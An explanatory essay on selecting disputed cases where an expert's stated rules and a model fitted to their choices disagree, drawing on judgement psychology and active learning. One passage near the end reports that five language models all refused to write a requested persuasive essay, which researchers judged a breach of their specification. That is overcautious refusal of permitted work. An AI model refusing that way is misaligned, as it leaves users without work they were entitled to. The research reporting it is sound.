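# Selecting and presenting disagreement cases for expert adjudication

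## Two models of one expert, and why they disagree

There are two ways to build a model of an expert's judgement. One is to ask the expert for the rules and apply them. The other is to fit a statistical formula to decisions the expert has already made. Psychologists have done both with stockbrokers and radiologists, mostly to learn how such people think. Computer scientists now do it to build software that decides or advises as a particular person would, for example on which patient should get a donated kidney or which charity should get a load of surplus food.

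A *rule-derived model* answers cases by applying the rules or weights the expert has stated. A *choice-derived model* answers them with a formula fitted to the choices the expert has made between cases. If both models give the same answer, the case is an *agreed case*, though the answer may still be wrong because the models can share a fault. If they give different answers, it is a *disputed case*. The error may be in the rules or weights the expert stated, in the expert's choices, or in one of the models. The natural remedy is to ask the expert to decide the case. The expert's answer is a *ruling*, and the step of giving rulings is *adjudication*. A ruling on a disputed case always counts against one of the two models unless the expert calls the case a tie, so these cases are a good use of an expert's time.

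### A score from stated weights

Take an invented archive that is short of space. Its curator has to choose which of two photographs to keep, and judges each on rarity, condition and local interest, all on a scale from 0 to 1. When a colleague asks the curator to share out 100 points among the three, rarity gets 50, condition 30 and local interest 20. Dividing by 100 turns the points into weights, and the rule-derived model is a weighted sum:

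score = 0.5 × rarity + 0.3 × condition + 0.2 × local interest

In general, for features x₁ to xₙ and stated weights w₁ to wₙ, the score is S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the model keeps whichever photograph scores higher. The curator might also state other kinds of rules, such as an exception (keep any photograph of the great flood) or a limit, and a program can apply those just as easily.

### A model from past choices

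The choice-derived model starts from a record of pairs of photographs and which one the curator kept from each. Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so the usual tool is a *random-utility model*. It assumes that each option has an average worth to the chooser, called its utility, that the worth felt at the moment of choice varies around that average, and that the chooser takes whichever option feels better at that moment. The average is again a weighted sum, u(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, but the weights β are unknown. Fitting the model means finding the β that make the recorded choices most probable.

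Two versions are standard, and they differ in the shape they give to the variation. In Thurstone's model the variation follows a normal distribution, and the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each option. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead:

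P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If utility is a weighted sum of features, these models are probit and logistic regression on the feature differences between the two photographs. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used normal noise to model the people involved in a food-donation service. Participants also scored each feature directly, so one person could have both a model fitted to their comparisons and one built from their scores.

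Suppose a Bradley–Terry fit to the curator's record gives coefficients of 5 for rarity, 1 for condition and 4 for local interest. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which we can compare with the stated weights. Here are two photographs under both sets of weights.

| Photograph | Rarity | Condition | Local interest | Score, stated weights | Score, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
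| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The rule-derived model keeps A by a *margin*, meaning the difference between the two scores, of 0.06, while the choice-derived model keeps B by 0.18. The photographs are equally rare, so the models disagree because they weigh condition and local interest differently. The stated weights make condition worth one and a half times as much as local interest, while the fitted weights make local interest worth four times as much as condition.

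Dividing the coefficients by their sum removes information about how consistently the curator chooses. Coefficients of 5, 1 and 4 imply that the curator would keep B about 86% of the time. Coefficients of 1, 0.2 and 0.8 give the same weights after division, but imply that the curator would keep B only about 59% of the time.

### What can produce a dispute

When a curator's stated policy conflicts with the model fitted to their decisions, the curator may lack self-knowledge, or the model may be wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, argued that the comparison involves two attempts to recover a policy, one by a statistician from the decisions and one by the judge through introspection, and that either may have failed. Such a dispute in the archive has at least six possible causes.

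The curator may have misstated the rule. Perhaps years of training courses stressed condition, so the curator gave it 30 points out of habit, but in practice accepts a good deal of damage in a view of the old market. In that case, the fitted weights match the curator's judgment better, and the description needs correcting.

The models may also disagree because the curator made mistakes while choosing, such as misreading a label when tired. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulates noise in the response, which is greater when two options are close in value, and noise in the preference itself, where the weights vary from one answer to the next. It also simulates people whose preferences settle only after a number of comparisons, so their early answers reflect a policy they no longer hold. The curator may never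 have seen the disputed pair before, but a few mistakes on other pairs can shift the fitted weights enough to make the models disagree about it.

Too few choices will do the same damage even without any slips. We can learn much about how the curator trades condition against local interest only from pairs in which one photograph was better preserved and the other was more locally interesting. If the well-preserved photographs also tended to be the locally interesting ones, even a long record may contain very few such pairs. This is an old problem in *policy capturing*, the psychologists' name for fitting a regression to a judge's decisions. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that the various indices of a feature's importance often disagree when the features are correlated.

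A model of the wrong form is harder to notice. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people who, when choosing between kidney patients, considered whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient and chose the one with more. A weighted sum cannot represent a threshold like the one for dependents. Suppose the curator discards any photograph with a condition score below 0.4, because it will not survive scanning, and otherwise ignores condition. If few photographs in the record fell below 0.4, a linear fit will give condition a small weight, perhaps the 0.1 in the example. The curator keeps A over B because B's condition score is 0.3, which is below the threshold. The rule-derived model then gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and the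 ruling does not prove that condition deserves a weight of 0.3.

The error left after fitting a model may come from the expert's slips, from the model having the wrong form, or from both. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe the convention in judgement research of using 1 − R² to measure a judge's inconsistency, where R² is the share of variation in the judgements that the features explain. By that measure, a curator who applied the threshold faithfully every time could still look inconsistent because the model could fit only straight lines.

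The two models can also disagree because both lack a feature the expert cares about. Suppose the curator cares whether another archive holds a print of the same photograph, and locally interesting photographs are usually the ones nobody else holds. The fitted weight for local interest will include the influence of the missing feature, but the stated weight will not, so the models will disagree. Where the missing feature is all that matters, both models can also agree and be wrong.

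Finally, there may be no error. The curator may sincerely believe that condition matters more than local interest, and just as sincerely choose to keep the scratched picture of a demolished street when looking at it. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed to a large body of evidence that ways of asking for a preference that should be equivalent produce systematically different answers. If that has happened here, more data will not resolve the disagreement, and the curator has to decide which way of thinking should govern the archive.

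### How well people know their own weights

Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared stated weights with weights regressed from decisions, and their view of how much to distrust an expert's description has changed.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, gave two young stockbrokers descriptions of 128 hypothetical companies. Each description gave one of two values for each of 11 factors, such as a high or low dividend yield, and the brokers rated every company on a nine-step scale from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending it. Slovic computed each factor's importance from the ratings in two ways, then asked each broker to spread 100 points over the factors. The first index measured how far the average rating moved when a factor changed. Broker A's points came extremely close to its values, and Broker B's were less accurate. The second index measured variance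 explained, and both brokers' points were far from its values. Slovic suggested that anyone who expects experts to have some insight should therefore prefer the first index. That may be reasonable, but if the index is chosen because it matches the brokers' points, the match can't also be evidence that the brokers had insight.

Dividing 100 points among factors also cannot express a preference for one factor that depends on another. Broker A liked a high dividend yield when a company's profit margin was falling and a low one when the margin was rising, and could give a sensible explanation when Slovic asked. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) supports this, reporting that where people's stated policies were essentially linear, those policies and the regression models predicted much the same judgements.

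Slovic and Lichtenstein published their large review, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, in 1971. In *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, John and Edwards (1978) wrote that the literature up to then suggested that stated weights were usually poor, but argued that later work had failed to confirm this. In their first experiment, they taught nine students an artificial formula for pricing diamonds over 100 trials with feedback, so that for once the true weights were known. They then asked the students for their weights and also estimated the weights by regression from the students' price estimates. Prices computed from the stated weights had a median correlation of 0.94 with prices from the true formula, against 0.97 for the regressed weights. But three of the nine students gave weights that did not match their own estimates,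 which matters more than the median to someone checking a single expert. All three put cut first, although carat weight counted for twice as much in the formula.

A correlation of this size is also less reassuring than it looks. If the curator's three features vary independently and equally widely, scores from the stated weights and scores from the fitted weights correlate at 0.90. If the features are also roughly normal, the two models still disagree on about one random pair in seven. The two sets of weights themselves, three numbers each, correlate at only 0.42, so studies that report correlations between scores cannot be compared with studies that report correlations between weights.

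The pessimistic view outlived the early evidence for it, largely because of a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people often misreport what influenced them and explain their own behaviour no better than an observer could. In one demonstration, shoppers tended to pick the right-most of four identical pairs of stockings and then said they had chosen it for its quality. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), reply that the shoppers may have been right that they chose on quality. Someone who inspects the pairs from left to right, and prefers each new one if it is no worse than the last, will choose the right-most pair while attending only to quality. A regression on such choices would give weight to position, which the shopper could truthfully deny having considered. Newell and Shanks argue that a test of self-knowledge should be reliable, ask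 about things relevant to what drove the behaviour, take place immediately or soon afterwards, and provide the same cues the person had when choosing. A curator who fills in a form about decisions made over several years is answering long after many of them, without the original cues.

The statistical model can also be wrong. Rakow describes treating a formula as if it were a human judge. The formula used seven pieces of information to predict whether an applicant would be offered a university place, but when he ran the usual linear regression on its outputs, the regression identified only five of the seven as reliably used. By the ordinary test, a human judge who made the same predictions and correctly reported using all seven would be found to lack insight into their own policy.

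Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to fix the method. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, described by nine attributes, and then reported the weights they thought they had used. The researchers fitted a weighted sum and several simpler strategies, such as going by a single attribute, to each participant's choices. The plain weighted sum best described only 40% of participants, though the studies of the 1970s and 1980s had assumed it for everyone. Reported and fitted weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. Many participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy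 estimated the weights less accurately than the participants did. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

This is the best evidence available that people can describe their own weights, and it should shift the burden somewhat away from the expert, though how far is less clear. The participants were members of the public making everyday choices, and they gave their reports straight after choosing. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits measured predicted it. Participants were worse at naming their strategy than their weights. Between 35% and 47% got their strategy fully right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. A student thesis on food choice by Farber (2026) reports limited awareness, but it had only 27 choices per person to cover nine attributes, which could explain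 part of the mismatch.

### The order of work

So neither a dispute nor a single ruling on A against B is enough to show who or what is at fault. A ruling for A would fit both the stated weights and the scanning threshold. Finding the cause takes a planned series of rulings, and whoever runs the check has six tasks.

The first step is to *select* cases on which the models differ, which resembles query by disagreement in machine learning. The second is to *pair* them so that each pair isolates the point at issue, as A and B do by being equally rare. Experts have limited patience, so the third step is to *budget* their rulings between disputed cases and a check on the agreed ones. The fourth is to *present* each pair without hinting at either model's answer, and the fifth is to *ask* for the right kind of response, which may be a bare ruling, a reason or a corrected rule. The last step is to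 *settle* the dispute by changing the stated rule, refitting or rebuilding the choice-derived model, adding a missing feature, or recording that the expert's principles and choices really do diverge.

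## Finding and ranking the disputed cases

An archive of 1,000 photographs has 499,500 possible pairs, and the two models disagree on about one in seven of them, or roughly 70,000. These disputed cases are easy to find because both models can evaluate every pair without the curator's help. Choosing the few dozen that the curator will see is harder.

One option is to draw disputed cases at random. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) did this for two classifiers that flag questions calling for a subjective or value-based answer. The study showed each participant ten of 50 questions on which the classifiers disagreed, to learn which classifier came closer to users' expectations. But a random draw gives every dispute the same chance of selection, regardless of how useful a ruling on it would be. Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for better ways to choose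 cases through active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program selects the cases for people to label.

### Query by disagreement

*Query by disagreement* means choosing the next case to label from those on which candidate models differ. Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification*, explain an early version by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, for a learner that meets cases one at a time and sorts each into one of two classes. Let H be the set of hypotheses the learner will consider, where a hypothesis is any rule that answers every case. The *version space* V is the part of H that fits all the labels so far, and the *region of disagreement* is the set of cases on which members of V differ:

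V = {h in H : h(x) = y for every labelled case (x, y)}

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}

The method then runs as follows.

1. Start with every hypothesis in H and no labels.
2. Take the next case.
3. If any two surviving hypotheses answer it differently, ask for the label.
4. If they all give the same answer, record that answer without asking.
5. Remove every hypothesis that contradicts the label, and return to step 2.

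Suppose the curator discards every photograph whose condition score is below a cut-off we don't know. If the curator has discarded a photograph scoring 0.3 and kept one scoring 0.7, the cut-off lies between those scores, so we need to ask the curator only about photographs in that range. If scores are spread evenly, the cut-off is near the middle and photographs arrive in random order, then with this method we ask about roughly 14 of the first 1,000 and infer the curator's decisions on the rest.

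Jamieson and colleagues show that for rules like this one, a fixed number of labels halves the worst error that any remaining hypothesis could have. The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels, n, whereas with randomly chosen labels it falls roughly as 1/n. This guarantee depends on the kind of rule, and would fail if the curator kept only photographs between two cut-offs.

It also depends on H containing the right rule and on every label being correct. A single wrong label from the curator permanently removes the right rule, and the remaining rules may all give the same answer on the cases that would have revealed the error. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni designed a version that tolerates errors. For each new case, it fits two hypotheses, one required to answer yes and the other no, and compares how many earlier labels each gets wrong. If one fits much better, the method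 records that hypothesis's answer. Otherwise, the curator labels the case.

### Committees and co-testing

For most kinds of model, no computer can keep track of every surviving hypothesis. *Query by committee* keeps a few representatives, lets them vote on each case, and requests a label for the case that splits the vote most. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes several ways to form the committee, such as drawing hypotheses at random from the version space or training each member on a resampled copy of the labelled data. Researchers have not agreed on the best size, but committees of two or three have worked well.

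*Co-testing* is a closer match for an expert's two models than a committee is, because committee members usually learn from the same data described in the same way. In *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2011) split the features of each case into "views", each of which should be enough to learn the task. To recognise the home pages of university courses, for example, one learner uses the words on a page and the other uses the words in links that point to it. Both train on the same few labels and then classify every unlabelled page. The algorithm gets a label for a page on which they differ, which Muslea and colleagues call a *contention point*. At least one learner must have been wrong about that page, so every label corrects a mistake. The algorithm then gives the label to both learners and repeats the process.

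In one set of tests, Muslea and colleagues compared methods on 33 tasks of extracting items such as prices from web pages. Each method started with two labelled examples and could use up to 18 more. Labelling randomly chosen contention points produced perfect extraction rules on 28 tasks, compared with 12 for a committee built by resampling and 7 for labelling random pages.

Even the best version of co-testing failed on three tasks because one view was much less accurate than the other. Most contention points were therefore mistakes by the weaker view. Labeling them helped neither view, since the weaker one lacked the information needed to correct them and the stronger one already had those cases right.

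### When one model is a fixed statement

The choice-derived model can be refit with new rulings, but the rule-derived model doesn't learn from labels, so its stated weights stay at 50, 30 and 20 until somebody changes them. If the curator overstated the importance of condition, the same dispute will recur across thousands of pairs, and a tenth ruling on it will add little to the first few. Whoever runs the check therefore has to notice when an issue is clear, stop asking about it and revise the rule.

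A strict version space would also exclude the stated rule from the start, since the curator's past choices almost certainly contradict it somewhere, if only by mistake. The rule has to stay in the comparison anyway, because the purpose of the rulings is to test it.

The two models also rest on different evidence, one on the record of past choices and the other on stated rules. A ruling resembles only the record, because it is also a choice about a particular pair. If an appealing street scene sways the curator in a way the curator would disown on reflection, the ruling will repeat the error in the record and count against a stated rule that was right. Muslea and colleagues could treat each label as the truth, but a ruling is weaker evidence, which is one reason to ask some experts to explain their rulings as well.

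An expert's two models can agree and both be wrong, so some of the review budget has to go to a random sample of agreed cases. Agreement is stronger evidence in a version space, where an answer shared by every hypothesis must be right if the method's assumptions hold.

### Scoring a dispute

The standard score for a committee is *vote entropy*. With C voters, of whom V(y) choose answer y, it is

VE(x) = −Σ (V(y)/C) log₂(V(y)/C)

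where the sum runs over the possible answers. With two voters the score is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ, so all 70,000 disputes in the archive would tie for first place.

A useful ranking needs to know how strongly each model favours its answer. For a pair of photographs, let M_R be the margin of the rule-derived model and M_C the margin of the choice-derived model, both taken as the first photograph's score minus the second's. A pair is disputed if the two margins have opposite signs. One score for it is the smaller of the two:

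s(x) = min(|M_R(x)|, |M_C(x)|)

This is high only if both models clearly favour their answers. It corresponds to Muslea and colleagues' aggressive strategy, which they recommend where there is little noise. For noisy tasks they suggest a conservative strategy, which picks the contention point where the two learners' confidence is closest to equal. The conservative strategy could put a pair with two margins of 0.001 at the top of the curator's list, and a ruling on that pair would be weak evidence against either model because each barely preferred its answer.

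The other natural score is the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the first photograph:

d(x) = |P_R(x) − P_C(x)|

Neither score is very informative until both models are on the same scale. The curator's stated weights in the rule-derived model add up to 1, but the Bradley–Terry coefficients were 5, 1 and 4, so their margins are about ten times as large. The smaller margin would then nearly always come from the rule-derived model, and the Bradley–Terry model would have almost no effect on the ranking. Dividing the coefficients by their sum solves the problem here. A more general solution is to divide each model's margins by their standard deviation over the whole pool of pairs, including those on which the models agree. This also works for a rule-derived model that awards points.

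Using probabilities takes more work. The choice-derived model already supplies them, as 1/(1 + e^(−10·M_C)) after the division. The stated weights don't show how consistently the curator chooses, so we have to estimate the steepness k with which P_R = 1/(1 + e^(−k·M_R)) best predicts the recorded choices. For this curator k would be about 8. We then check the probabilities against choices that weren't used in the fitting. Where a model gives a photograph 80%, the curator should have chosen it about 80% of the time. The drawback is that k reflects how well the rule predicts past choices rather than how firmly the curator holds it. If the curator would defend a rule but often fails to follow it, k will be small and all the rule's disputes will look mild.

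Here are four disputed pairs from the archive, including the original A and B.

| Pair | Differences in rarity, condition, local interest | Stated margin | Fitted margin | Smaller margin | P(first), rule-derived | P(first), choice-derived | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0, +0.6, −0.6 | +0.06 | −0.18 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| C, D | 0, +0.9, −0.6 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
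| E, F | +0.04, +0.7, −0.25 | +0.18 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| G, H | −0.12, +0.9, −0.95 | +0.02 | −0.35 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Both scores rank the pair C and D first and the pair E and F last, but they reverse the order of the other two pairs. The probability score ranks G and H second because the choice-derived model gives H a probability close to 1. The rule-derived model scores G only slightly above H, so a ruling for H would be weak evidence against the stated weights. Ranking by the smaller margin is the better default for a check meant to test both models, and it needs no calibration.

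A score that uses probabilities should also apply only to pairs on which the models disagree. If one model gives the first photograph 55% and the other gives it 95%, they agree on the answer, but their probabilities are further apart than those of two models that disagree by giving it 45% and 55%. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a committee score in Settles's survey that measures how far each member's probabilities are from the committee's average, has the same problem.

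Some evidence from human participants favours large margins. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed participants the same pairs of kidney patients several times and found that answers were less stable when the model fitted to that person had a small margin. A ruling on a large-margin pair is therefore more likely to be the same next week. But answers were also less stable on pairs with several features favouring each patient than on pairs where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. A dispute with two large margins often has strong considerations on both sides, as C and D do.

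*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes *conflict*, where a person's priorities strongly favor opposite choices, from *indifference*, where none of them gives much reason to choose. Ranking by the smaller margin moves pairs that both models treat as near-ties down the list, but it may concentrate conflicts at the top. An expert's hesitation over those top pairs doesn't show that they were badly chosen.

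Odd cases also tend to rank near the top of a list. Settles notes that committees tend to select outliers, which are controversial but provide little information about ordinary cases. One remedy is to multiply a case's disagreement score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, raised to a power that sets how much typicality counts. Typing errors need a separate check, since a condition score entered as 9 instead of 0.9 could produce the largest margin in the archive.

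### Separating disputes from sampling noise

The choice-derived model would have come out a little differently if the curator had happened to judge other pairs. To see whether a dispute depends on that luck, take the record of n choices, draw n from it at random with replacement, and refit the model. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and for each disputed pair compute

r(x) = refits that contradict the rule-derived model on x / all refits

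If the record held 60 choices between random pairs, r would be above 90% for three of the pairs in the table, according to a standard approximation. For E and F it would be only slightly over half, so a few more choices could make that dispute disappear, and it makes sense to collect them before asking for a ruling. Methods that build committees by resampling use the same refits to find cases on which the refits disagree with one another, whereas in a good disputed case the refits agree with one another and contradict the stated rule.

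The stated weights should be tested in a similar way. A person who assigns points in multiples of ten could easily have meant 50, 25 and 25 when they wrote 50, 30 and 20. If the weights are changed to 50, 25 and 25, A and B tie, and the rule-derived model switches from G to H, which ends that dispute. C and D still have a stated margin of 0.075. Of the four pairs, only C and D pass both tests.

Resampling may not reveal that a dispute comes from using the wrong kind of model. If the curator actually applies the scanning threshold, nearly every linear refit may make the same mistake, which would make r high. Resampling single choices also assumes that the recorded choices are independent. If the curator made 30 of them in one afternoon while tired, resampling whole sessions is safer.

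### Keeping one conflict from filling the list

With weighted sums, we can trace each dispute to its source. If w are the stated weights and v the fitted ones, then

M_R − M_C = Σ (wⱼ − vⱼ)(Aⱼ − Bⱼ)

where the sum runs over the features. For A and B the total is 0.24, half from condition and half from local interest. Because both models give rarity the same weight, every dispute between them concerns condition against local interest, so the top 40 pairs would put much the same question to the curator 40 times.

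Real rules usually have exceptions and limits too, and these produce other kinds of dispute that may rank far down the list. It makes sense to group disputes by the feature that contributes most, or by the stated rule that produced the answer, and then take the highest-scoring case from each group in turn. Exact repeats should be removed first. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, a study of a help service for supercomputer users, found only 927 distinct opening questions in 1,229 sessions, and one question appeared 33 times.

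Sorting by hand becomes impractical with very large pools. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had hundreds of thousands of written scenarios. They converted each one to a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, then picked a subset that lay as far apart as possible, weighting the distances towards scenarios that caused more disagreement. This method includes cases unlike any others, so it works against a score that favours typical cases. I expect spread to matter more for finding unknown faults, and typicality to matter more for deciding which fault to repair first.

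Whoever runs the check must also decide whether to rank the disputed cases once or re-rank them after every ruling. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) compared a fixed order of questions with one that the program updated after each answer. In its simulations, updating helped most in larger problems with few questions. But updating makes each question depend on earlier answers, which is a weakness if those answers are misleading.

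### When choosing the questions stops helping

In simulations from 2024, Keswani and colleagues tested how much active selection helps when people don't fit the theory's assumptions. Each simulated person scored cases on 3 to 15 features, usually using a weighted sum with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The person judged 5 to 50 pairs of cases, a program fitted a linear model to those judgments, and the researchers checked the model's predictions on 1,000 new pairs. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

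They compared random pairs with two active methods. *Version-space selection* asked about the pair closest to the current model's boundary, where its margin was smallest. *Bayesian selection* kept a probability distribution over possible models and asked about the pair whose answer should reveal most about which model was right:

information(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is high when the plausible models are each confident but disagree, so Bayesian selection is the method more similar to ranking disputes by margin.

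In the first set of simulations, people changed their weights partway through. Some kept only their most important feature, some kept one feature at random, some went from one feature to many, and some switched to entirely new weights. Both active methods beat random pairs before the change, but not always after it. In the second set, people decided in a way that the linear model could not represent, and the third set added noise.

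| What the simulation changed | Bayesian selection compared with random pairs | Version-space selection compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights change, 5 features | Often better after the change: within 10 pairs if the person dropped to the top feature early, within 20 after a switch to new weights | Slower to recover |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 pairs, 10 features | Similar or worse in many cases | Similar or worse in many cases |
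| Person uses a decision tree | Slightly better after 30 pairs with many features, similar or worse with few | Similar or worse with few features |
| Person combines features | Better after 30 pairs if combinations are few | Better after 30 pairs if combinations are few |
| Model lacks some of the person's features | Advantage shrinks as more are missing | Advantage shrinks as more are missing |
| Noise in the response | Better, even with a lot of noise | Better with little noise, similar with a lot |
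| Noise in the weights themselves | Similar at almost every level of noise | Similar at almost every level of noise |

Active selection therefore lost its advantage most clearly when the weights varied from answer to answer or when the model was badly wrong. It did harm mainly when there were many features and the person's preferences changed late, because the method kept choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied. Keswani and colleagues expect it to recover eventually, but an expert with time for only 50 rulings may finish before it does.

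These results do not transfer directly to disputes between a stated rule and a fitted model. The simulated program chose questions to improve its own predictions, whereas half of a dispute's score comes from the stated rule, which earlier answers cannot distort. That should offer some protection when preferences change, though the simulations did not test it. A badly wrong model keeps a program from learning efficiently, but when the purpose is to check an expert, it is one of the faults that rulings are supposed to uncover.

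### Evidence from people

The 2025 study by Keswani and colleagues shows that the problems in the simulations occur in practice. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, each with 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and on average people changed their answers to these between 6% and 20% of the time. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

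The researchers split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and on the stability of their fitted models. The 147 people who were stable on both tended to rely more on their most important feature over time, a milder form of the first change in the simulations. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and shifted the weights between them, which looks more like the noisy weights under which active selection had no advantage. One standard model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the stable one. A median split always labels about half the participants unstable, so the size of the group is little guide to how common the problem is. The participants were members of the public judging hypothetical patients, and specialists may be more stable.

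All the pairs in that study were random or fixed in advance, so it cannot show whether active selection would have done better. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asked people actively selected questions, ten for each of two robot tasks. It varied the program's starting assumptions and whether the program explained its questions, but had no group that answered random ones. Flanigan and Si tested Bayesian selection in simulation. When simulated people who were torn between priorities had to choose anyway, by habit or at random, the program learned much less accurately on some measures and slightly less accurately on others. Letting them report indecision made learning considerably faster. None of these studies had people answer both actively chosen and random pairs, the comparison that Keswani and colleagues called for in 2024.

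### Disputes in a help service and in written model rules

The help service studied by Jiang and colleagues shows why disputes should not automatically be settled in favor of a confident model. The service, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses a chatbot to answer questions about the laboratory's supercomputers. When an answer is poor, an ordered list of 28 rules assigns a cause, such as missing documentation or a failed search. An AI judge then searches the documentation itself and checks the assigned cause. The judge and the rules disagreed on 354 of 2,169 chatbot answers, or 16%. Two fully independent models might have disagreed more often, because the judge examines a cause the rules have already assigned.

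Jiang and colleagues had expert labels for 98 of the answers they used to improve the system. The judge was right and the rules wrong on ten of them, and the reverse was true on seven. The judge's confidence poorly predicted which was right. It reflected the kind and amount of evidence the judge had found, and was often highest when the judge and the rules already agreed. In an earlier test on 45 separate answers, the rules alone matched the experts 64% of the time and the judge alone 71%. Accepting the judge only when its confidence was at least 0.8 lowered this to 67%.

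Knowing which rule had produced the disputed answer was more useful. The judge helped most when the rules had inferred a cause from missing or weak evidence, because it could look for more. Accepting the judge's answer only for those rules also reached 71%, so the test does not show that this is better than always accepting it. The warning applies to margins as well, although the judge was not a model fitted to the experts' choices. A large margin means that a formula strongly favours an answer, but only rulings can show whether such answers are more often right. After the first few dozen rulings, it is worth comparing the winners with both the margins and the rules involved.

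Zhang and colleagues used disagreements between language models to look for faults in *model specifications*, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice, and collected answers from twelve models. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. For each request, they calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value and used the larger as the disagreement score. Because this score draws on twelve answers and a seven-point scale, it can rank disputes by size, whereas two yes-or-no votes show only whether there is a dispute.

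They then used three language models to judge whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's specification. All five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of the requests that caused high disagreement among them. If widely different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In one such case, helping would break a safety rule, and refusing would break the instruction to assume good intentions.

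However, the judges agreed only moderately with one another. One flagged 48% of answers as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36% each. The check also counted ambiguous answers as failures. Requests on which the models disagree may also be harder for the judges to grade, which would inflate the difference.

A list of disputed cases leaves out faults that all the models share, because those faults produce no disagreement. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues judged that this broke the specification's rule on presenting views from across the range of opinion.

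## Building pairs that separate the two models

A ranked list shows where the two models differ, but the curator can't rule on a list. Someone has to decide whether to show the curator one photograph or two, and which ones.

### One case or two

A single case suits an expert who normally judges cases one at a time, such as a radiologist reading scans. It also works for testing an absolute limit. To find out whether the curator discards every photograph with a condition score below 0.4, you can show them a damaged photograph that scores below 0.4 and ask whether they would keep it.

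Single cases are less useful than pairs for comparing weights, because turning a score into a verdict requires a cut-off, and the cut-off may be wrong. Photograph A scores 0.58 on the stated weights and 0.46 on the fitted ones, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the models disagree on whether to keep it. If the curator discards A, the stated weights may be wrong, or they may be right and the curator may require a score above 0.58 to keep a photograph. The cut-off doesn't affect a comparison between two photographs, because it applies equally to both.

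Another problem with asking for a rating instead of a verdict is that people's ratings shift with whatever they rated just before, as Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*. In a choice between two items, people judge each item against the other. In research on how acceptable sentences sound, such choices also give more statistical power than ratings of single sentences. Pairs are therefore the better default when the dispute is about weights.

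### The arithmetic of a disputed pair

Let d be the list of differences between two photographs, first minus second. Each model's margin is the dot product of d with its weights: multiply each difference by the weight for that feature and add the results. For A and B, d = (0, +0.6, −0.6), which gives the familiar margins of 0.06 and −0.18. For C and D, d = (0, +0.9, −0.6), which gives

M_R = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.15

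M_C = 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.15

C and D are a stronger test of the stated rule, which barely prefers A to B but clearly prefers C to D.

When two photographs are equally rare, the choice between them depends on a single ratio of weights, r, which is the weight on local interest divided by the weight on condition. The stated weights give an r of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and the fitted weights give 4. If the condition gap is c and the interest gap is i, a weighted sum keeps the better-preserved photograph whenever r is below c/i. A ruling on A and B therefore shows whether r is above or below 1, and a ruling on C and D shows whether it is above or below 1.5. If the curator keeps C, that counts against the fitted value of 4 but doesn't establish the stated value of 0.67, because r could just as easily be 1.2. Telling those two values apart takes a further pair.

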